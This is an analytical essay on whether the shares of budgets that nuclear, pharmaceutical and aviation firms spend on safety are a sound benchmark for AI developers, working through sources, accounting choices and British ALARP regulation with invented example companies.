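# Whether safety spending ratios from nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals are a valid benchmark for AI developers

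## Safety spending ratios and the argument from other industries

Critics who think artificial intelligence (AI) companies spend too little on safety often compare them with older industries whose products can kill people. They point out that drug companies spend most of their research money on safety and quality, and that builders of nuclear plants spend at least a fifth of the capital cost on safety, while AI companies spend a few percent. They conclude that AI companies should spend much more.

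The pharmaceutical version comes from Schons (2024), in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. Schons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials, estimated that safety and quality take 50 to 90 percent of the cost of developing a drug, against low single digits at AI companies, and called this an "inversion" of the pattern in medicine and aviation. The nuclear version is more recent. On the discussion forum LessWrong, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, took 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost as the nuclear figure and asked AI companies to commit 25 percent of their compute, the computing power they use to train, study and run models. (ECI is a score for how capable a model is.)

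Some comparisons with these industries are about safeguards rather than budgets. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, wants AI companies to copy the layers of redundant safeguards in aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026). A company could follow that advice at many levels of spending.

### What a safety share is

The percentages above are all safety shares. A safety share is what an organisation spends on safety in some period, divided by a stated total for the same period:

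safety share = safety spending in the period ÷ stated total for the period

A safety spending ratio depends heavily on which total the safety spending is divided by. For example, Larkfield, an invented AI company, earns $12 billion in revenue in one year. It spends $8 billion on research and development (R&D) and another $20 billion on building data centres. The R&D budget is made up of $6 billion for compute and $2 billion for staff and everything else. Larkfield spends $600 million of that budget on safety, with $240 million going to compute and $360 million to staff and outside testers.

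| Safety spending counted | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | Revenue, $12 billion | 5% |
| $600 million | R&D budget, $8 billion | 7.5% |
| $600 million | Capital cost of data centres, $20 billion | 3% |
| $240 million (compute only) | R&D compute, $6 billion | 4% |
| $360 million (all but compute) | R&D spending other than compute, $2 billion | 18% |

A critic and Larkfield's press office could truthfully give different figures for its safety spending ratio, 3 percent and 18 percent respectively. The 3 percent also isn't a share of a total, as the nuclear ratio is. A nuclear plant's capital cost includes its safety systems, but the cost of Larkfield's data centres doesn't include its safety researchers, so dividing one by the other only compares two separate amounts.

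Ratios can also be confusing. If safety spending is a tenth of all other spending, it is one eleventh of the total, or about 9 percent. Schons uses "1:10" in both directions. For drugs, the upper end of the range means spending ten times as much on safety as on development. For AI, the proposed minimum evidently means spending a tenth as much on assurance as on training, since Schons adds that it falls short of one-third.

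Deciding what counts as safety spending is harder than choosing what to divide it by. A model that follows instructions more exactly is less likely to do damage and also easier to sell, so the work that produced it could be counted as safety or commercial spending. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that could support limits on capabilities R&D, the work meant to make models more able. They would rather classify too much work as capabilities than too little, partly because companies might otherwise relabel their projects. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, likewise count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. A safety share calculated this way will be low, while a company that counted every project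 with some safety benefit would report a much higher share for the same work. Westover and Sheffield would also exclude some narrow product development from capabilities R&D, so not everything outside that category is safety work.

The ratios also cover different periods. Nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), and a drug can take a decade, so a safety share for either usually covers a whole project. AI figures cover much shorter periods. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies report their use of compute every two weeks, and the figure that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in September 2026 covers about one week in July. Suppose half of Larkfield's safety spending falls in the ten weeks before it releases a model, while its R&D spending stays level all year. The safety share of R&D is then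 almost 20 percent in those weeks and under 5 percent in the rest of the year.

Even a carefully defined safety share is an input measure. It records the money, staff or compute that goes into safety, but not how much safety results. Olson (2026), for example, used rough estimates of staffing rather than spending in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and guessed that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

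### Compliance, assurance and research

Money goes to safety for different purposes, and a single percentage can hide the mixture.

Compliance spending is money spent to meet an existing safety standard. A company building a typical modern power reactor pays for a containment building, a heavy shell of concrete and steel, because the regulator expects one. A drug company pays for the clean rooms, records and quality checks that satisfy good manufacturing practice, the official rules for producing medicines. A frontier AI company pays to prepare disclosures under a California law, which Fortune (2025) described as the first to make such companies disclose safety information about catastrophic risks.

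Assurance is the testing, checking and documentation meant to show that a product is acceptably safe. A reactor's engineers calculate what would happen if a large cooling pipe broke, and document whether the emergency systems would keep the fuel from melting. A drug company tests a compound on animals and then, in clinical trials, on people. An AI developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, break into computer systems. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls on developers to go further and write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies in aviation and medical devices already write them.

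Safety research is the search for ways to make a system safe, or to show that it is safe, where no adequate method is known. Nuclear laboratories have deliberately melted reactor materials to learn how a damaged core behaves. Animal studies do not reliably predict which compounds will injure the human liver, so toxicologists look for laboratory tests that would. In AI the usual example is interpretability, the attempt to understand how a model works internally. Anthropic has an interpretability team. It also has a "red team" that examines what its models could mean for cybersecurity and biosecurity, but that work is closer to assurance.

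These categories overlap. Clinical trials are partly compliance, since regulators require them, but they are probably better classed as assurance because their purpose is to produce evidence. Tests of AI models are also hard to classify, because inventing a test is research but running an established one on a new model is assurance.

### What AI developers pay for, and what safety covers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and its main expense is compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before, according to the research group Epoch AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Developers use compute to train new models, answer customers' requests and run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in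 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Developers also pay researchers, engineers and sales staff.

Dean and Larsen give an invented breakdown of one company's compute. Capabilities R&D takes 64 percent, serving customers 19 percent, other R&D 4 percent, and safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse while customers use the models, another 4 percent. Most of the remainder is idle. The classifiers could be counted as either safety spending or a cost of serving customers. If all the "other R&D" is safety work, counting the classifiers as safety spending doubles the safety share of total compute from 4 percent to 8.

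In its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offered the division of its compute as one of three public measures of AI development. It called compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But it also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a compute share does not directly show the total effort (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家, 2026, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Larkfield's accounts fit this pattern, with safety receiving 4 percent of compute spending and 18 percent of other R&D spending. Safety's share can also fall while safety work expands, if the total R&D budget grows faster. If Larkfield tripled its R&D budget next year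 and doubled its safety spending, the share would fall from 7.5 percent to 5 percent.

"AI safety" covers several dangers, and people disagree about which ones the term should include. Misuse means that someone uses a model to cause harm, such as by committing fraud or attacking a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct it. Reliability concerns whether a model makes errors that hurt the people who depend on it. Bengio and colleagues discuss misuse and loss of control together with large-scale social harms such as growing inequality. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber risk, loss of control and the automation of AI research, which could amplify the other risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that Anthropic has concentrated on possible future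 catastrophes at the expense of harm from current systems, including everyday chatbot errors. Someone who shared Khlaaf's view would count work on those errors as safety spending, while someone concerned only with catastrophe might count it as spending on product quality.

Drug development fits this list imperfectly. Schons notes that trials are designed to test whether a medicine harms the patients who take it, not to catch people using it as a weapon.

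### The argument in steps

Neither Schons nor ptd sets the reasoning out in full. Each moves in a few lines from an industry's figure to a recommendation, and the steps between have to be filled in. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. Mature hazardous industries devote a large share of their spending to safety.
2. That share is roughly what safety in those industries requires.
3. AI safety work is similar enough to theirs for the share to carry over.
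4. Outsiders can measure AI developers' share on the same basis, and it is much lower.

Conclusion: AI developers should raise their safety share to a similar level.

Someone with access to the right accounts could check Premise 1, but accounts alone can't establish Premise 2. An industry that spends half its budget on safety might need to spend that much, might spend too much because its rules are wasteful, or might still spend too little. Its share can serve as a standard for others only if its spending roughly matches what is needed.

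The third premise, which concerns the work itself, would be easy to accept if AI developers mainly had to apply known methods, as a manufacturer does when it follows good manufacturing practice. It is harder to assess where the methods do not exist yet. ptd's proposal shows how much the words "on the same basis" matter in the fourth premise, because it starts from a share of the capital cost of a power plant and ends with a share of compute. The one published figure from a frontier developer is also based on compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in that July week.

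The argument also assumes that AI is dangerous enough to be compared with these industries. Schons thinks it is more dangerous, and writes that the worst harm anyone envisages in drug development is about the level at which AI experts begin to speak of catastrophe. A reader who thinks AI is no more hazardous than office software could accept all the industry figures without having a reason to accept the conclusion.

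"Raise the share" is also ambiguous, because a developer can do it in several ways. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety can come from either of the other two uses. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for capabilities, 5 for safety and 35 for serving customers. Safety is then 5 of the 65 units of R&D compute, or about 8 percent. Moving 10 units from capabilities to safety raises the share to 23 percent, while taking the 10 units from customers raises it to 20 percent. Moving 45 units from capabilities to customers would raise the share to 25 percent without any additional safety work, although slower capabilities research might itself reduce risk.

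### A warning sign or a target

People draw weaker and stronger conclusions from the same comparison. The weaker conclusion is that a low safety share is a warning sign. It gives outsiders a reason to look harder at a developer, as an unusually small maintenance budget would at an airline, but it does not settle how much the developer should spend. The stronger conclusion is that the industry share is the right target, so if that share is 25 percent, a developer at 6 percent should roughly quadruple its own.

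ptd comes closest to the strong reading, since the 25 percent is simply the midpoint of the nuclear range. Even so, ptd calls the demand "obviously, not enough" and values it partly as a precedent for stricter commitments later. Schons is nearer the weak reading than the 50 to 90 percent figure might suggest. Having made that comparison, Schons asks AI developers for about a tenth of training costs, possibly more, which is nowhere near the drug industry's share. The better-known call by Bengio and colleagues for at least one-third of AI R&D budgets takes its yardstick from spending on AI capabilities instead of from another industry.

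The strong reading depends more heavily on the premises than the weak one. If the true nuclear figure were 10 percent, the strong reading would give a target of 10 percent instead of 25, while a developer at 6 percent would still look low on the weak reading, though by a smaller margin. The weak reading also doesn't require AI safety work to closely resemble reactor engineering, because it doesn't use the nuclear figure as a target. It does require the figures to be comparable. If 6 percent of compute and 25 percent of capital cost measure different things, the gap between them may not be a warning of anything.

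A developer that spends a smaller share on safety than other industries do can open its work to inspection and try to show that its safety methods are cheap and effective. That evidence can address the concern if the low share is treated as a warning sign, but it would not help if the industry share is the target, because the developer's share would still be too low.

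## What the nuclear, aviation and pharmaceutical figures count

Premise 1 of the argument is that mature hazardous industries devote a large share of their spending to safety. Schons puts the share at 50 to 90 percent for drugs, and ptd puts it at 20 to 30 percent for nuclear plants. Schons also tentatively suggests that aircraft makers spend about as much on testing and quality assurance as on manufacturing. How far these figures support the premise depends on what each author counted as safety spending and what total they divided it by.

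### Drug development

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (November 2024), Schons breaks down the cost of a typical drug that takes $1 billion to develop. Failed candidates account for $330 million, preclinical work (laboratory and animal studies done before human testing) for $225 million, clinical trials for $335 million, and process development and manufacturing for $100 million. These add up to $990 million, presumably because of rounding. Schons says actual totals range from under $1 billion to over $2 billion per approved drug.

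To get from this list to a safety share, someone has to decide which items are safety spending. Schons names the ingredients, which are clinical trials, animal studies, failed candidates and the extra cost of good manufacturing practice, but doesn't add them up. Adding them up in different ways gives very different answers:

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One animal experiment, Phase 1 and 4 trials, manufacturing quality | $120 million | 12% |
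| One animal experiment, Phase 1, 3 and 4 trials, manufacturing quality | $176 million | 18% |
| All clinical trials, manufacturing quality | $379 million | 38% |
| All clinical trials, all preclinical work, manufacturing quality | $604 million | 60% |
| All clinical trials, all preclinical work, manufacturing quality, failed candidates | $934 million | 93% |

The 12 percent covers work done mainly to find out whether the drug causes harm or to keep bad batches away from patients. Phase 1 trials, which look for a safe dose in a small group of volunteers, cost $4 million each, and a drug needs 1.7 on average. Phase 4 trials, which follow a drug after it goes on sale, cost $20 million each, and a drug has 3.2 on average. The two phases together cost about $71 million per drug. The $5 million for animal testing is the top of Schons's price range for a single experiment. Schons doesn't say how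 many experiments a drug needs, and ten at that price would raise the 12 percent to about 16 percent.

The figure for manufacturing quality is also uncertain. Schons lists $66 million for regulated manufacturing and attributes two-thirds of it to quality and testing and one-third to making the drug, so the table uses $44 million. But $66 million is about two-thirds of the $100 million manufacturing budget, so Schons may mean that the full $66 million goes to quality and testing. In that case, the lowest share in the table becomes 14 percent and the highest 96 percent.

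Even the bottom of Schons's range, 50 percent, is fairly generous. Counting all spending on clinical trials and manufacturing quality as safety spending gives only 38 percent. Reaching 50 percent means counting another $121 million from preclinical work or failed candidates, and much of that money has other purposes. Preclinical work includes many rounds of laboratory tests and small test batches, some of which help chemists find a compound that works. Schons writes that companies abandon failed candidates "mostly for efficacy or safety reasons", but the money spent on a drug that was dropped because it didn't help patients isn't safety spending in the ordinary sense.

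Clinical trials are the hardest item to divide because most test efficacy and safety together. In Phase 2, doctors give the drug to patients who have the disease to see whether it helps them, and also record side effects. Phase 3 does both on a larger scale. The same patients, doctors and blood tests serve both purposes, so there is no single correct amount to count as safety spending.

If a vaccine causes a serious side effect in one person in 1,000, the chance that none of the *n* people who take it has the side effect is 0.999 to the power *n*, or about 5 percent when *n* is 3,000. A trial of that size would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one case, and Schons gives roughly 3,000 as the minimum for vaccines where developers must be able to detect harms this rare. If 2,000 people would have been enough to show that the vaccine works, and the trial costs $10,000 per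 person, the full trial costs $30 million. One accountant could count only the $10 million spent on the extra 1,000 people as the cost of safety. Another could count the full $30 million, because a trial purely for safety would have needed all 3,000 people. Both methods are defensible, but they put the safety share of the same trial at 33 percent and 100 percent.

Schons calls safety evaluation probably the biggest single cost in drug R&D, ahead of testing for effectiveness, but the breakdown doesn't separate the two. By the essay's own figures, Phase 1 is the cheapest phase, at about $7 million in total, and Phases 2 and 3 together cost $82 million, compared with $71 million for Phases 1 and 4. These figures contradict Schons's description of Phases 1 and 4 as the most costly combination of trials, which would help the case for a high safety share because those phases are the most concerned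 with side effects.

Schons acknowledges that it is difficult to separate the costs because "virtually everything revolves around" producing a safe and reliable drug. There is also a reasonable case for the broad count. A useless drug can hurt patients who take it instead of one that works, so evidence of efficacy is partly evidence of safety. Acceptable risk also depends on the benefit. A dying patient might reasonably take a medicine with side effects that would rule out a vaccine for healthy people. But a critic who counts efficacy testing at drug companies should also count similar work at AI companies, such as testing whether a model gives correct answers, which would raise the AI figure too.

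The $335 million for clinical trials includes the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Schons's prices for individual trials don't include it. Multiplying those prices by the average number of trials gives about $153 million for all four phases, so more than half of the $335 million is something other than the direct cost of trials. The cost of capital is high because drugs take so long to develop. At a return of 10 percent a year, a dollar spent eight years before approval counts as $2.14. Clinical development alone takes 5.9 to 7.2 years for most drugs and 13.1 years for cancer drugs, so a cancer drug can have a higher total even if its trials cost the same to run.

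The 12 percent figure is too low in one respect, because it divides trial costs without capital by a total that includes capital. If Phase 1 and Phase 4 carried their proportional part of the $335 million, the narrow share would be about 20 percent. The figure may be too high in another respect, because Schons presents the $1 billion as the cost of getting a drug approved, but Phase 4 trials happen after approval. Removing their direct cost from both the safety spending and the total lowers the narrow share from 12 percent to about 6.

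These figures are all calculated from one physician's estimates, and part of the manufacturing breakdown comes from what Schons calls "expert experience". Economists' studies of drug costs don't easily settle the question either, because they usually divide spending by stage of development rather than by purpose. Such a study could confirm that trials cost $335 million without showing how much of the money was for safety. Drug companies clearly spend a great deal of their R&D budgets on finding out whether a product is fit to sell, which supports a version of Premise 1. The stronger claim, that they spend most of those budgets on safety, holds only if safety is defined to include much of the work of testing whether drugs are effective.

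### Nuclear plants

The nuclear figure is harder to interpret because it comes without a breakdown. ptd puts the share spent on "safety protocols and procedures" at 20 to 30 percent "at the lower bound". This suggests that the true share could be higher, in which case the 25 percent that ptd asks of AI companies is the midpoint of a minimum estimate. ptd's sources are an old report in a US Department of Energy database and a single answer, from the reactor vendor Hitachi, in a European survey.

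The survey concerned small modular reactors, which vendors hope to build more cheaply by making much of the plant in factories. It came from a working group on supply chains. According to a presentation published by SNETP (2022), a European platform for nuclear research, the group was to identify the key features of a supply chain for such reactors and analyse the gaps and hurdles. Other groups handled licensing and financing. A vendor's answer to a supply-chain survey is weak evidence of what whole plants cost. Nobody in the European Union had finished a small modular reactor by then, so Hitachi must have been either estimating the cost of a future plant or drawing on experience with other reactors. A vendor that wants simpler requirements may also have reason to emphasise their cost.

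The other source's age is itself a problem because the rules have changed so much. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says safety regulation grew greatly during the 1970s and 1980s, requiring more materials and labour in each plant. A share from before that period wouldn't describe later plants, and one from the middle of it might describe plants that builders were altering as the rules changed.

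The ratio also depends on what "safety protocols and procedures" includes. Suppose a reactor costs $8 billion to build. Of that, $1.2 billion goes to the containment building and emergency cooling systems, $800 million to inspections, quality checks and paperwork, and $1 billion to a year's delay while workers redo part of the plant to meet a new safety rule. Taken literally, protocols and procedures might mean only the inspections, checks and paperwork, which are 10 percent of the total. Adding the safety equipment, another 15 percent, brings the share to 25 percent, the same as ptd's midpoint. Including the delay brings it to 38 percent.

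Even equipment is hard to classify as safety or non-safety. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, stop the chain reaction in an emergency, but operators also use them to adjust the reactor's power, which a plant would need to do even if nobody cared about accidents. Counting the whole system as safety spending therefore overstates the cost of safety, and leaving it out understates it.

Some safety costs don't appear as equipment. According to an old article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safety measures had entered cost estimates both directly and indirectly, through additional safety features, more engineering labour, longer construction and larger contingency allowances, which are money set aside for surprises. If builders set aside more because a regulator might change the rules, the extra could reasonably count as a cost of safety regulation, but the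 accounts may not distinguish it from money set aside for bad weather.

The total also depends on whether it includes interest. Studies of nuclear costs often use the overnight cost, which leaves out interest during construction, as if the plant were built overnight. Suppose the $8 billion above is an overnight cost and interest adds $2 billion. The $2 billion of safety equipment and procedures is then 25 percent of the overnight cost but 20 percent of the full construction cost, unless part of the interest also counts as safety spending.

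Delays are the most contentious item. The Cato Institute notes that in the worst cases builders had to redo work midway through construction to meet new standards, and that the effect of regulation is hard to separate from management problems and design decisions. For example, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned a room full of cables and led to some later rules. A builder who has to reroute cables in a half-finished plant pays for the new cables and barriers, for tearing out the old work, and perhaps for other crews to wait. The barriers are clearly a safety cost, but the waiting might be due to the new rule, a manager's poor scheduling, or both.

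The money also passes through several companies. When a reactor vendor changes its design, the change can alter the work of the firms that design the rest of the plant, buy its parts and build it. Each may need compensation for the disruption, so no single firm's accounts show the full cost of the change.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined why American plants had become so expensive, using five decades of construction data that included the overnight costs of 107 plants. Later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first plant of that design, contrary to the expectation that costs fall as builders gain experience. MIT News reported that changes in safety rules could explain some of the excess cost but were only one of numerous factors. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed the gap between expected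 and actual costs to the industry's poor ability to cope with construction conditions that vary from site to site and year to year.

Their work examines why costs grew, so it can't supply a safety share by itself. A containment building planned from the start, for example, adds to the safety share but not to the overrun. But the findings are a good reason not to attribute the high price of American reactors entirely to safety. In the example above, if the new rule caused only a quarter of the $1 billion delay, the safety share would be 28 percent instead of 38.

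Another nuclear statistic is close to ptd's range of 20 to 30 percent, but it doesn't confirm that range because it measures something else. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, used data from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, to examine regulatory capital spending, which is roughly what plants invest to meet regulators' requirements. It was 18.8 percent of all capital spending in 2008 and 24 percent in 2010. These figures cover upgrades to plants that were already running, as a share of everything the owners invested that year. They exclude the containment buildings and cooling systems that the owners had paid for decades earlier.

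That share can change quickly for reasons that have little to do with how much safety a plant needs. It rises if owners postpone other investments, even if regulatory spending stays the same. Here regulatory spending also grew, from $629 million in 2006 to $2 billion in 2015, or from $9.6 million to $32.7 million per plant. The American Action Forum puts the per-plant increase at more than 340 percent, but it is about 240 percent, to 3.4 times the original level. Part of the later growth probably reflects the Fukushima accident of 2011, after which the US regulator ordered plants to add backup equipment.

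A safety share of 20 to 30 percent is still plausible for a new reactor. Containment, emergency cooling, backup power and their documentation are expensive, and a plant with no safety requirements could leave most of them out. But the sources are too limited to show that the share is 25 percent rather than 15 or 40.

### Airliners

Schons's figure for aviation is the most tentative of the three. Schons bases it on a "brief investigation" and says the ratio needs a closer look. The essay says developing a new passenger aircraft costs $10 billion or more, about ten times as much as a drug. Testing and certification take several years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons suggests that the ratio of testing and quality assurance to "actual manufacturing costs" is closer to 1:1.

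It isn't clear what "manufacturing" means here. Schons puts the price of a new airliner in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If the ratio refers to building one aircraft, the maker spends perhaps $100 million on testing, about 1 percent of a $10 billion development budget and less than Schons's own estimate for testing and certification. If it refers to the whole production run, a maker that builds 1,000 aircraft at $100 million each would have to spend $100 billion on testing and quality, ten times what it spent on development. Schons probably means that safety spending, in the form of testing and quality assurance, is about half of the development budget, or roughly $5 billion.

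The same essay's numbers also support a much lower figure. Testing and certification cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is between 2 and 9 percent of $10 billion. The share reaches 50 percent only if several billion dollars of other engineering work counts as safety. Schons explains that safety and quality assurance are part of every step of aircraft R&D, which is surely true, but doesn't estimate how much they cost at each step.

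Before a regulator certifies that an aircraft design meets its safety standards, the manufacturer typically shows in a test that the wing can carry one and a half times the highest load it should ever meet in service. The test is easy to classify as safety spending, but the design work that made the wing strong enough is harder to classify because the same engineers were also trying to make it light and efficient. Safety could well take half of the budget if all of that work counts, but very little if only the test does.

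Software raises a similar difficulty. Developers of aircraft software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure would be. At the most critical level, where a failure could bring the aircraft down, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, a rule might let the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after landing, open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests are enough to check this rule. The reversers must open when both conditions are true and stay shut in the two cases where only one is true. A decision with ten separate conditions needs at least 11 tests, and the developer must also document how the tests relate to the software's requirements.

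Much of this spending is for safety by any definition. But no airline would buy an aircraft with untested software, so a manufacturer would pay for some of the testing even without a safety standard. The cost of safety could mean the whole testing budget, or only the part beyond what customers would demand anyway.

### Comparing the three figures

The industry figures also can't be compared directly, because each is a share of a different total. If a drug company spends a fifth of its revenue on R&D, for example, then 50 to 90 percent of R&D is only 10 to 18 percent of revenue. That is still a large amount of money, but it no longer suggests that the industry spends most of its money on safety. The nuclear figure would change in a similar way if its total included decades of fuel, staff and maintenance.

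Premise 1 is probably true in a loose sense, since all three industries spend heavily on testing, and nuclear plants also spend heavily on protective equipment. But the evidence for any particular percentage is weak.

| Industry | Figure | Safety spending counted | Divided by | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50–90% | Clinical trials, animal studies, failed candidates, manufacturing quality | R&D cost per approved drug, including capital | Schons: a physician's essay, partly from expert experience |
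| Drugs, narrow count | 12% (6–20% with other treatments of Phase 4 and capital) | One animal experiment, Phase 1 and 4 trials, manufacturing quality | Same | Arithmetic on Schons's estimates |
| Drugs, broad count | 93% | All trials, all preclinical work, failed candidates, manufacturing quality | Same | Arithmetic on Schons's estimates |
| Nuclear, new plants | 20–30% | "Safety protocols and procedures" | Capital cost | ptd: a forum post citing an old report and one vendor's survey answer |
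| Nuclear, running plants | 18.8% (2008), 24% (2010) | Capital spending to meet regulations | All capital spending that year | American Action Forum: a think tank using trade association data |
| Airliners | About 1:1 | Testing and quality assurance | "Actual manufacturing costs", probably the rest of development | Schons: a brief investigation, explicitly tentative |
| Airliners, testing and certification only | 2–9% | Testing and certification | Development cost of $10 billion | Arithmetic on Schons's round numbers |

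## Whether spending shares in those industries show how much safety needs

Even an exact figure for the nuclear or drug industry would not settle Premise 2, that the share an industry spends on safety is roughly what safety requires. Whether that is true depends on how companies arrive at their spending. In all three industries, a regulator usually decides how safe a product has to be, and the company then works out how to meet that standard and pays for it. Nobody has to set the share spent on safety in advance, though it can be calculated afterwards.

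### What regulators require

The core safety rules in these industries set requirements for equipment, risk and evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactors to have emergency systems that can cool the fuel after a large pipe breaks. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires any failure that would bring down an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Food and Drug Administration must reject a new drug if the tests don't show that it is safe for its proposed use. None of these rules sets a percentage of the company's budget. The NRC does require owners to set aside money for dismantling a reactor, but the minimum is a dollar amount based on the reactor's type and size.

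British law practically rules out setting required safety spending as a percentage of a company's budget. Employers must protect people from harm "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, cannot consider a company's size or finances when it judges whether they have done so. A rule that fixed safety spending at a fifth of the budget would require a rich company to spend more than a poor one running an identical plant.

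### As low as reasonably practicable

Engineers usually call the British standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

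Most decisions don't require that weighing. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that HSE already accepts as satisfying the law. A company may use other precautions if it can show that they work at least as well. Best practice is more than the law requires, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

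Where the hazard is new or complicated, the company must also ask what more it could do. ONR expects it to look first for ways to eliminate the hazard, then to reduce it, and only then to control it. Replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that doesn't burn is therefore better than adding fire extinguishers.

The company then compares the cost of each further measure with the harm it would prevent. The cost includes equipment, training, maintenance and any production lost because of the work, minus whatever the measure saves. Under ALARP, the company can reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not merely greater than it, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE has no formula for what counts as gross. ONR cites a former head of HSE, who suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor that costs could be up to three times the benefits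 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the suggested factor was about two where the risk was low and around ten where it was higher.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the test to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. At HSE's 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for each death, that harm comes to about £37 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life, so eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE thinks the company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times that, or about £93,000. If the plant cost £50 million, that would be less than 0.2 percent of its cost.

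If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. A nuclear operator sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which ONR assesses, but the courts ultimately decide whether the operator has obeyed the law.

### Two plants that meet the same standard

Suppose two companies each build a £100 million chemical plant to make the same product. An explosion at either plant would cause the casualties in HSE's example, and both companies have to get the risk down to 1 in 100,000 a year.

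Northgate heats a flammable solvent to a high temperature, and its owner needs £30 million of blast walls, gas detectors and automatic shutdown equipment to meet the standard. Southgate uses a newer process that runs at a lower temperature, where the solvent is much less likely to ignite, so its owner needs only £4 million of protective equipment to meet the same standard.

| | Northgate | Southgate |
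|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | £30 million | £4 million |
| Rest of the plant | £70 million | £96 million |
| Safety share | 30% | 4% |
| Chance of an explosion | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |

An engineer now proposes a £60,000 valve that would remove the remaining risk. The valve costs about 6.5 times the £9,283 benefit, so with a factor of 10 both owners have to install it. If it cost £200,000, or about 22 times the benefit, neither would have to. The owners' safety shares don't affect either decision.

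If Northgate were the benchmark, Southgate's owner would have to spend another £26 million on safety, although the plants are equally dangerous. Southgate's approach would rank higher in ONR's order of preference, because it deals with the hazard before adding equipment to contain it. Some of Southgate's other £96 million arguably went to safety too, if the low-temperature process needed more expensive machinery. But HSE accepts that the cost of reducing risk in a new installation can't be separated from the cost of building it.

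The same test can give different answers at old and new plants. If Northgate had only five years left to run, eliminating the risk would be worth about £1,860 and the limit would be about £18,600, so the owner could leave out the £60,000 valve. ONR may accept this kind of argument if the plant's closing date is irrevocably fixed and typically no more than ten years away.

### Whether the rules make companies spend too much

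If rules force companies to buy precautions that do very little, the industry's safety spending share will be higher than safety requires. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce commissioned by the UK government, concluded that nuclear regulators often make decisions whose cost is out of proportion to the risk.

Radiation targets are one of his main examples. British law limits a member of the public to 1 millisievert a year from nuclear sites. ONR also has a much lower objective of 0.02 millisieverts, below which its inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements. The objective combines a risk of death of one in a million a year, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable, with an estimate that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds 5 percent to a person's risk of fatal cancer:

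0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures. ONR's safety assessment principles adopted lower dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had been falling, although ONR acknowledged that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

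Fingleton also describes a filter that Hitachi's reactor business added to its design during a British review. He says the change was expensive and reduced the radiation dose by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If he means the limit for the public, and 100,000 people each avoided that dose every year, the filter would prevent about one death in 2,000 years. HSE's checklist doubles the value of preventing a death from cancer, but even if spending could be 10 times the benefit, that would justify only about £13,000 a year. ptd relies on a survey answer from Hitachi that may count changes like this as safety costs.

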